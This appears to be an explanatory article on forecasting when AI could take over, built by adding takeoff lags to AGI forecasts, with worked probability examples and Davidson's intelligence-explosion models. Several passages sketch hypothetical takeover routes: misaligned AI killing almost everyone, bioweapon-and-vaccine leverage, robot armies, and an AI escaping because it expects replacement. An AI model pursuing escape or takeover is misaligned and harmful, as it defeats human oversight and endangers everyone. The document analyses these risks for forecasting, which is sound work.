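# Dating AI takeover capability from AGI timelines and takeoff lags

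## Takeover capability and how dates for it are derived

AI takeover capability is the ability of an AI system, or of many acting together, to take control of the world from humans if it tried. Most forecasters estimate indirectly when AI will have this ability. They start with a forecast of an earlier milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do), and add the time they think it would take to get from there to a system capable of takeover.

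Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be doing all AI research by 2032 and thinks three more years of progress would produce systems able to overpower humanity. The forecaster's date for takeover capability is then 2035. Full automation of AI research is the starting milestone, the three years are the lag, and systems able to overpower humanity are the endpoint. Both the 2032 date and the three-year lag are guesses with wide margins, so a careful forecaster adds probability distributions instead of single numbers.

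Forecasters seldom separate these parts so clearly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research dates the full automation of AI research to around 2030 or 2031. Greenblatt gives a later date for AI that outperforms all humans at every job. Neither event is a takeover, so deriving a takeover date from them requires a further argument that such AI could also overpower humanity.

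### Why forecasters start from an earlier milestone

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, came with a short survey of AGI forecasts. Prediction platforms gave even odds of AGI by 2030, people at Anthropic and OpenAI named years as early as 2027 and 2028, and AI academics polled in 2023 gave much later dates. The group also forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Any takeover date calculated by adding a lag to one of these forecasts moves with it, in this case by about a year and a half,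 unless the lag also changes.

Forecasters can also tie these earlier events to partly measurable trends. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three to date the Automated Coder: the length of coding task that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2x, thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder at about 20x. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or about 21 months.

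The inputs to these dates are uncertain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated that AI sped up their work by 4x on average, while a study by the evaluation group METR found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. The group's dates also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it, so a takeover date calculated from them depends on the same assumption. Forecasts of the speedup can still be checked against the next year's data.

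Takeover capability is much harder to define and test for. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considered directly forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found this "much more confusing", partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. There is also no agreed test for the capability, and only an actual takeover would be conclusive.

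The lag between AGI and takeover capability is also hard to study. The AI Futures Project describes work on what follows full automation of AI research as even newer than work on AGI dates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that the participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other an early plateau. New data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and would interpret the same data differently. Estimates of the lag therefore depend more on argument than estimates of the AGI date do.

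### The starting milestones

AGI is the most popular starting point but also the worst defined. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas Wikipedia's definition requires AI to match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people think this milestone has already passed. Around the end of 2025, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, already met OpenAI's definition or came close. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence because the model could not yet do things like manage a profitable vending machine, but she did not think the term was worth arguing over much.

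Wording alone can move a forecast by decades, even between descriptions that many readers would take for the same thing. The academics polled in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for machines able to fully automate every human occupation.

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, and its December 2025 post gives a test for each. An AI qualifies as an Automated Coder if an AI company could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the company's computing power.

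The next milestone is full automation of AI R&D, when AI does all the research and engineering that improves AI. Besides coding, this takes research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project requires taste equal to that of a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. Its milestone covers only software. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" more broadly, to include designing and manufacturing better chips, so full automation in their sense would presumably come later and leave less to automate afterwards.

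A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical test is whether the system, if placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. When the group plots its forecasts for "AGI", it means TED-AI.

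### The endpoints

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project uses the same remote-work test but requires the AI to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. This standard covers only cognitive ability, not weapons, factories or robots, so a forecaster who treats ASI as sufficient for takeover is assuming that such an AI could acquire whatever else it needed.

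A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI that would have such an advantage in a world without comparable systems could likewise lack it in a world full of them. The entry adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, since a ruler may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

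Bostrom expected a single project to gain this kind of lead during a rapid rise in machine intelligence, unless developers had joined forces beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, could not see how one small project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined, which is also trying to improve its software. This objection is weaker against takeover capability in general, because many systems from many companies could have that capability jointly.

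Cotra proposes a physical criterion, self-sufficient AI. This means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The ability to learn the necessary work is not enough, because if people still build and repair the power stations, AI that could learn to run them may not do so in time.

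How these endpoints relate to takeover depends on the kind of takeover. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI could firmly control the world while people still did key physical work. Lifland describes one way this might happen in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. AI releases a bioweapon for which it already has vaccines, then gives the vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. If that would work, AI becomes capable of takeover before it is self-sufficient, and a forecast of self-sufficient AI gives too late a date for takeover capability.

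### Why "AGI plus two years" has no fixed meaning

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and something far stronger. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's 2014 definition as the time from the first human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Later authors have used the word with different start and end points. For example, Bostrom's human level was a representative adult with present-day tools, so a takeoff that starts from TED-AI leaves out the progress from that level to the level of the best experts in every field.

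To illustrate with invented dates, suppose the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, full automation of AI R&D in 2029, TED-AI in 2030, superintelligence in 2031 and self-sufficient AI in 2034. A forecaster who uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI and thinks takeover requires superintelligence will report a lag of one year. One who calls the 2028 system AGI and thinks takeover requires self-sufficiency will report six years, even though the two agree on when each milestone arrives. "AGI plus two years" could mean the period from full automation to superintelligence, or from some point in 2032 to self-sufficiency, so it is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies what marks the start and end.

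Worse, a reader can combine one person's date with another person's lag. If someone with a loose definition of AGI expects it in 2028, and the reader adds the one-year lag that belongs to TED-AI, superintelligence appears to arrive in 2029, two years too early. This is a real risk because people with the very shortest AGI timelines are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of AGI, as Cotra observes in a 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence. The takeoff they expect therefore looks longer than it would from a stricter starting point.

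In the same essay, Cotra explains why the lag now matters so much. A decade ago, arguments about AI risk were often about whether AGI was more than a century away or might be as close as twenty years. Today, even many people who are relatively unworried expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects they also believe that AI will take very long to transform the physical world, or that AGI will be one more innovation that sustains ordinary economic growth. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive has therefore become a disagreement about what follows it. Cotra would rather measure takeoff by the pace of physical technology than by superintelligence, which, like AGI, is a slippery term.

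### Capability, attempt, success and the point of no return

Adding a takeoff lag to an AGI date gives only the date when AI could take over, even if both endpoints of the lag are fixed. People often confuse this date with three others: when AI would try to take over, when it would succeed, and when people lose the power to prevent it.

*AI 2027* dates some of these separately. In the branch where the AI companies keep racing, misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) becomes superintelligent in December 2027 but waits until 2030 to kill almost everyone. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked why it would wait two years. Lifland answered that the AI loses very little by waiting, because by then it has the situation under control and can use the time to build robots, factories and power plants until it is sure it can manage without people. He admitted that the team had not thought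 much about the exact timing. Whether a capable AI ever attempts a takeover depends on its goals, and when it does so also depends on what it stands to lose by waiting.

An AI can also attempt a takeover before it is capable of succeeding. According to Lifland, a misaligned system that cannot pass its goals on to the next model may expect to be replaced, and decide to escape because it has little to lose. Such a system might try and fail years before any AI has takeover capability. A successful takeover may also be completed years after AI becomes capable of it, since even a campaign that AI is bound to win may take that long.

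The last of the four dates comes from Kokotajlo's 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo argues that the date people should care about is the point of no return, the day those working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In one example, a superhuman AI is still locked in its box, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

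In the second and third examples, no AI could yet overpower humanity when people lose the chance to act. The point of no return can therefore fall well before takeover capability, so a forecast of 2035 for takeover capability does not mean that people have until 2035 to act. Takeover capability can also come first, as when a system could take over but has not yet tried, and its developers could still shut it down if they moved first.

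Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case the point of no return has no exact date, and anyone who wants to assign it a year must first decide how much lost influence is too much.

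## Adding an uncertain lag to an uncertain arrival date: Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 forecast

In his August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt gave a median of around 2033 for AI that beats every human on the job, two or three years after his median for the full automation of AI R&D. He means an AI that could take any post, from chip engineering to Texas politics, pick up the work and outperform the best people. But he also said that once he saw AI fully automating AI R&D, he would expect the later milestone "probably within a year".

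This looks like a mistake, since his median for full automation is 2030 or 2031, and 2031 plus one year is 2032. Greenblatt remarked only that the difference between two medians can be bigger than the median difference. He gives a fuller explanation in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post about software engineering (SWE), where the discrepancy is larger. He estimates a median of about 1.75 years from "AI R&D parity" to top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), but his medians for the two events are about 3.5 years apart. Parity is the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire all its human programmers and AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, a slightly weaker condition than full automation.

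### Why medians do not add

Call the arrival date of the starting milestone A, the lag L and the date of the endpoint T, so that T = A + L. If the lag has the same distribution whenever the milestone arrives, A and L are independent, and the distribution of T is the convolution of the other two:

P(T = t) = Σ P(A = a) × P(L = t − a), summed over every possible arrival year a.

The chance that the endpoint falls in 2032, for example, is the sum, over all possible arrival years, of each year's probability times the probability of the lag that leads from it to 2032. With continuous dates, an integral replaces the sum.

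The mean of T is always the mean of A plus the mean of L, but medians don't generally add this way. Half the probability lies below the median, and the median is the same whether the other half lies a year later or a century later. Forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long tail of late dates, and so do forecasts of lags. A long delay at either stage makes the endpoint late, whereas an early endpoint needs both stages to go quickly. The median of T therefore tends to be later than the sum of the medians of A and L. If the long tails were on the early side, it would tend to be earlier.

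In an example with invented numbers, the starting milestone arrives in 2028 (25%), 2031 (30%), 2036 (25%) or 2050 (20%), and the lag is 1 year (55%), 4 years (25%) or 20 years (20%). The medians are 2031 and 1 year, which add up to 2032.

However, only three combinations reach the endpoint by 2032. The milestone can arrive in 2028 with a lag of 1 or 4 years (25% × 80% = 20%), or in 2031 with a lag of 1 year (30% × 55% = 16.5%). The total is 36.5%, well short of half. A 2031 arrival with a 4-year lag adds 7.5% in 2035, and a 2036 arrival with a 1-year lag adds 13.75% in 2037. That takes the total to 57.75%, so the median is 2037, five years later than the simple addition gives.

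The table gives the cumulative probability for this case and for two others in which arrival and lag are related.

| Endpoint reached by | Lag independent of arrival | Short lags go with early arrivals | Long lags go with early arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 13.75% | 25% | 0% |
| 2032 | 36.5% | 55% | 15% |
| 2035 | 44% | 55% | 35% |
| 2037 | 57.75% | 55% | 60% |
| 2040 | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| 2048 | 69% | 80% | 80% |
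| 2051 | 86% | 80% | 100% |
| 2054 | 91% | 80% | 100% |
| 2056 | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| 2070 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Median** | **2037** | **2032** | **2037** |

The mean is late 2040 in all three cases.

### When the lag depends on the arrival date

If the arrival year and the lag are related, the formula should use P(L = t − a | A = a), the probability of each lag given that arrival year, instead of P(L = t − a).

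If short lags always accompany early arrivals, the 1-year lag goes with 2028 and 2031, the 4-year lag with 2036 and the 20-year lag with 2050. This leaves only four endpoint dates: 2029, 2032, 2040 and 2070. The median is now 2032, because the median arrival date is paired with the median lag and the two add exactly. But the earliest and latest dates also become more likely. The chance of reaching the endpoint by 2029 rises from 13.75% to 25%, and the chance of not reaching it until 2070 rises from 4% to 20%.

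If long lags accompany early arrivals instead, the dates fall closer together. The median is still 2037, but the endpoint cannot come before 2032 or after 2051. The correlation therefore matters a good deal when estimating the chance of takeover capability before 2030, even where it doesn't change the median.

Greenblatt expects the lag to be shorter if arrival is early. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he reasoned that early automation would be a sign of high returns to the inputs AI companies were already using, and that those returns would also make later progress fast. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also says that takeoff will probably be slower if AI R&D automation arrives late.

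Limits on hardware support the same conclusion. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms, was growing about 13-fold a year. He thought the rate might fall to two- or threefold if the amount of computing stopped growing, and he expected growth to slow after about 2030 as AI used up the available chip production and investment. If automation arrived long after that slowdown, automated researchers would be speeding up AI progress from a slower starting rate.

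In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was unsure whether the project's model was right to associate earlier arrival with faster takeoff. Part of him thought that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated by then. He also thought that the first methods to reach the threshold would use compute inefficiently. AI researchers could then make large gains just by removing the waste, and would have plenty of hardware to run the improved systems.

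Both arguments could be right, since Greenblatt's is about how much progress each unit of research effort yields and Kokotajlo's is about how much hardware is available when automation arrives. Their effects would then partly cancel. Greenblatt's argument seems more reliable for arrivals in the next decade, because hardware stocks will differ less between an early and a late date than they would over thirty years. Kokotajlo's is stronger for an arrival in the 2050s.

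The correlation also affects Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 years, which applies only if AI R&D parity comes before 2035. He thinks late arrivals tend to have long lags, so this condition removes many of the longest ones. The difference between 1.75 and 3.5 years comes partly from the long tails and partly from the condition, but his published figures are not enough to separate the two. He would expect an even shorter gap if parity came in mid-2028, and it would be wrong to add 1.75 years to an arrival in 2045.

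### A chance of "never"

Some forecasters also allow that the milestone may never happen. In September 2025 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he put 80% or 90% of his probability on the next ten years or so. The remaining 10% to 20% covered much longer timelines, including one in which AI fizzles out and people try again decades later, "or maybe never". In December he gave a 6% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050.

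Any chance that a milestone never arrives makes its mean date infinite. The median still exists as long as that chance is below 50%, but it may move later. Suppose the starting milestone in the independent case above has a 10% chance of never arriving, and the other arrival probabilities shrink in proportion. The chance of reaching the endpoint by 2037 falls to 52%, so the median stays at 2037. With a 20% chance of never arriving, it falls to 46%, and the median moves to 2040. A forecaster who gave the median only for futures in which the milestone arrives would still say 2037.

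The lag can also be "never", if AI automates its own research but progress then stops short of the endpoint. Suppose each stage has a 30% chance of "never". The median arrival is then 2036 and the median lag is 4 years, which add up to 2040. But the chance of ever completing both stages is 70% × 70% = 49%, so the endpoint has no median date.

### Why Greenblatt expects a short lag

Greenblatt's one-year lag comes from his median estimate that fully automated research would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year. AI advanced from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the little over three years before the interview. He compares five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to Mythos 5.

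He expects AI that matches the top human researchers to build better AI, which then does better research. Tom Davidson and others have modelled this feedback loop formally. A year is too short to build much new hardware, so most of the gain would have to come from better algorithms and data. Greenblatt estimates that training Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as much computing as training GPT-3. To repeat that jump on fixed hardware, the AIs doing the research would have to match all the improvements people found between the two models, then find enough further ones to make up for the missing factor of 1,000. Greenblatt thinks five years of overall progress would take very roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

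Even that may be too low. He thinks a model trained today with GPT-3's computing budget would be moderately better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. If so, six years of better algorithms produced about three years of overall progress, and five years of overall progress would take ten years of algorithmic progress. Both ratios are rough, but the higher one would make his one-year estimate harder to reach.

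Greenblatt thinks such a speed is possible because AI companies can check so much of AI research automatically. A company can give an AI eight graphics processors, have it train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible, and reward it for the result. It can do the same with image models, or with short training runs on a larger language model. A researcher who wants to double training speed can also see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often cannot tell how close they are to a proof. The gains from separate improvements also tend to combine. Greenblatt expects what AI learns on these small tasks to carry over to the largest training runs fairly well, though not perfectly.

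Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that the most valuable research is so easy to check. He argued that no quick score would have led an AI to look for scaling laws, the regular relationships between a language model's performance and its size, data and computing power. He added that by 2030 people may have made all the easy discoveries. Greenblatt agreed that Patel could be right, but he sees machine learning as a shallow field compared with mathematics, since even scaling laws take only a few minutes to explain. He thinks AI mainly lacks good intuition about the details of experiments, and that it can gain this intuition from practice.

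His own tests, described in April, support both of them to some extent. On two very large software projects with results that were easy to check, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He also gave it a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week, mostly because it was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. That task was also easy to check, so easy checking was not enough by itself. But these tests used models from early 2026, and by August Greenblatt thought that AI could match mediocre human researchers and that its judgement was improving.

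### Human data, compute and jobs that AI cannot practise

Patel's next objection was about data. AI companies spend billions of dollars on examples and training tasks from human experts, and he thinks this is a large part of why AI is so good at coding. If AI needs the same help with every other profession, automated researchers cannot supply it, and progress will slow to the rate at which companies can hire people to write the material.

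Greenblatt replied that without the last two doublings of expert data, AI would be only a little worse. He credits most of the improvement in training tasks to companies learning which tasks to build, and to AI that helps build them. Companies also spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential despite a small share of spending, but the spending figures don't show that expert data is. Greenblatt was also considering only a reduction in expert data, not its complete loss.

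Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that could help settle the argument. They are training some models with each year's algorithms since 2019 on the best 2026 data, and others with the best current algorithms on each year's data. Greenblatt cautioned that much of the improvement in data comes from better filtering of the same internet text. AI researchers could do that filtering without human experts, so he would count it as an algorithmic gain. The experiment will probably not settle the argument unless it separates filtering from new expert work.

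Patel also asked why human intelligence had not already produced faster progress. Many researchers were trying to make language models reason in 2022, but the breakthrough came only after companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt answered that researchers lost a lot of time to bugs and badly chosen settings, and that abundant computing power makes up for such mistakes. Fast and careful AI workers would make fewer of them. He conceded that decisions about the largest experiments are the hardest to automate, since a company gets only a few tries.

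In the 2025 interview, Greenblatt thought it plausible that a severe compute shortage would let full automation speed up progress only two- or threefold. At that pace, four or five years of progress would take between 16 months and two and a half years. This assumes that the speedup lasts and that progress without automation would have continued at today's rate. Diminishing returns or slower growth in computing could make it take longer. Still, a compute shortage would have to be much worse than Greenblatt thinks likely to extend his lag from about a year to a decade.

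Patel was most sceptical about jobs that nobody can turn into a training exercise, such as running a business for years, negotiating a trade deal or persuading a president. He thinks a very clever graduate would do badly in charge of talks with Iran, and he sees no reason why AI that had practised only on checkable tasks would do better. Greenblatt expects companies to train AI to learn quickly in unfamiliar situations, so that it could learn chip engineering on the job at the manufacturer TSMC. He pointed out that AI can already learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person learns in perhaps a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel said that whether this kind of learning extends from code to politics is an empirical question.

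But AI may not need political skill to become dangerous. Greenblatt argued that AI extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world even if it remained a poor politician. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and Maxim guns but no idea how Parliament works. If that is right, the doubts about untrainable jobs are a reason to expect AI that beats all humans at every job to arrive later, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of takeover capability.

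By the end, Patel was more inclined to believe that automation would speed up AI research significantly, but was still not sure it would produce five years of progress in one year.

### How the forecast changed

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI R&D within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which put his median at about 2033. After the release of GPT-5 that summer, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation within three years was about half as likely as he had thought in January.

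He reversed much of this in 2026. In April, he described raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%, with 30% for the weaker milestone of AI R&D parity. He made most of the change in February, after several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI to manage such tasks about 4 times as long as those it could do in METR's test suite, but the factor seemed to be about 20.

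In April, his median for AI R&D parity was early 2031, close to the 2030 or 2031 he gave for full automation in August. The later milestone seems to have moved more. Adding the 3.5-year gap to early 2031 puts his April median for TED-AI in the second half of 2034, while in August he gave 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. This change may mean little, because the two milestones are not defined identically and Greenblatt warns that his numbers shift when he thinks about them further. The median lag also fell, from 1.75 years to about one, partly because full automation is a later starting point than parity.

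### From Greenblatt's milestones to a takeover date

In the 2025 interview, Greenblatt guessed that AI would probably not have a high chance of taking over when it first automated an AI company, but that the chance would rise quickly as it improved. Some of the routes he described need only fast, well-coordinated AI of about human ability, which could, for example, release bioweapons once it had its own industrial base, or turn robot armies against the governments that built them. Both routes require physical equipment, so the date when AI could take over would depend on how fast people and AI build robots as well as on how clever AI becomes. Greenblatt called the value of intellectual labour in a takeover a big source of disagreement.

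The April post has a milestone closer to takeover capability, "AI stack + conflict parity". It applies the same comparison, between firing the humans and going back to 2020's AI, to all the work needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing. Greenblatt's median for it is late 2034. The test measures how much AI contributes to work that people may still direct, so passing it would not prove that AI could defeat humanity. But an AI population that passed it would have most of the skills and equipment needed for a takeover by force. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, which would delay the milestone.

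A median of 2033 or 2034 also allows a substantial chance of earlier dates. In August, Greenblatt said that in his most likely scenario the situation becomes really concerning in about three years, or around 2029. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date usually comes before the median.

He also put the chance of an actual AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40%. AI cannot take over without being capable of it, so his probability of takeover capability by 2040 must be at least that high. It should be higher, because he thinks developers might build AI that could take over but never does.

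## Tom Davidson's models of takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

Greenblatt's one-year lag relies on a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Tom Davidson has built two models of this loop. He published the first in 2023 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and much of the later modelling uses its concepts. He published the second in 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation.

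### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

In 2023 Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He counted a task only if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and if there were enough computers to replace everyone doing it. His takeoff time therefore depends on what AI could do, and firms might take much longer to adopt it.

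The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the software. Algorithms that need a tenth of the computing for the same result therefore count as a tenfold gain. A developer can raise a training run's effective compute with better software, cheaper chips or more money.

Davidson guessed that AGI, which he defined as AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that could do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times larger takes roughly ten times the compute. An argument for a large gap is that AI is unusually good at some tasks, such as those that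 reward memorising a lot, so it might be able to do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

Davidson then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. Modeling the limits on human research in more detail raised this to 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research cut it to five. He then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. This was lower partly because the gap can't be large if AGI is easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

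Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would do 20% to 40% of those in AI research and speed that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Faster research would soon let AI do more of the tasks, which would speed up research again. AI research does seem to be more automated than most other work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with only broad human oversight by August 2026, up from 1% in March.

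Davidson adjusted the model's results by eye to allow for things it left out. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 post about the report, he gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. If takeoff is instead measured from AI that can do 20% of AI research to AI that can do all of it, the chances fall to 10%, 30% and 70%, because AI can do 20% of AI research before it can do 20% of the work in the whole economy.

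Davidson separately guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software by more than ten, and the software's efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

Takeover might not require that extra year. Davidson wrote that once AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently. He also expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could do this. On these views, AI probably becomes capable of takeover shortly before AGI or at about the same time, so the lag after AGI is zero or negative. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, which puts takeover capability in the early 2040s.

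That date now looks late, since Greenblatt and others expect full automation of AI research around 2030. Davidson had assumed that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 computing operations. When he lowered this to 10^31, the probability he gave to a takeoff of less than a year rose from 25% to 40%. Like Greenblatt, he therefore expected takeoff to be shorter if AGI came earlier.

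### Why acceleration depends on r

The 2023 model covers software, chips and spending together. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden asked how far AI could advance through software improvements alone after it had fully automated AI research. A company can use better software almost immediately, but new chip factories take years to build.

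The answer depends heavily on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research that people and AI have ever done on the problem. Doubling it makes software four times as good if r is 2, and 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those machines, but each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. When r is 2, a doubling of research produces four times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. When r is 1, it produces twice as many, so the next doubling takes just as long. When r is 0.5, it produces only 1.4 times as many, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

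The table shows five doublings of cumulative research, the first of which takes six months. It assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research.

| r | Software gain per doubling of research | Length of fifth doubling | Total software gain | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 24 months | 5.7x | 67 months |
| 1 | 2x | 6 months | 32x | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 2.3x | 3.4 months | 64x | 23 months |
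| 2 | 4x | 11 days | 1,024x | 12 months |

Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Progress can't speed up forever, because software must eventually reach physical limits. Davidson and Houlden had to guess how far away those limits are, and Davidson based the guess on interviews about how much more efficient software could become than the brain. In a later comment, he agreed that their range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

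### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in a field's research effort with the improvement in its algorithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of r of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

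More recent estimates are similar or higher. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but does not establish it.

The data also has problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. Computing power grew quickly over the same period and may have produced some of the gains credited to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

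Deciding what counts as a doubling of software is also difficult. If AI needs half as much computing to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. If it needs half as much computing to train, the company can train a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models the two kinds of gain separately. Efficiency gains increase the research done with each unit of computing, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do.

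### How many years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden put about a 60% chance on a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance on it compressing more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace, which includes gains from more computing, although in their model all the progress must come from software. Greenblatt's median of four or five years falls between their three-year and ten-year thresholds.

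To turn these probabilities into a date for takeover capability, a forecaster must estimate how much progress separates AI that can automate research from AI that can take over. If full automation comes in 2030 and the gap is three years' worth of progress, the chance of takeover capability by 2031 is about 60%. If the gap is ten years' worth, the chance is about 20%. Both chances would be lower if AI also needed its own robots and factories.

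Chan and colleagues give an example that uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

In the example, software progress takes 17 months to reach ten times today's speed. The nine doublings in that time would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the average speed-up over the period is much less than tenfold. The example also starts at today's speed, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation speeds up research immediately. If that immediate speed-up were eightfold, the same nine doublings would take about two months. Over the first few years' worth of progress, the size of this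 initial jump can matter as much as r.

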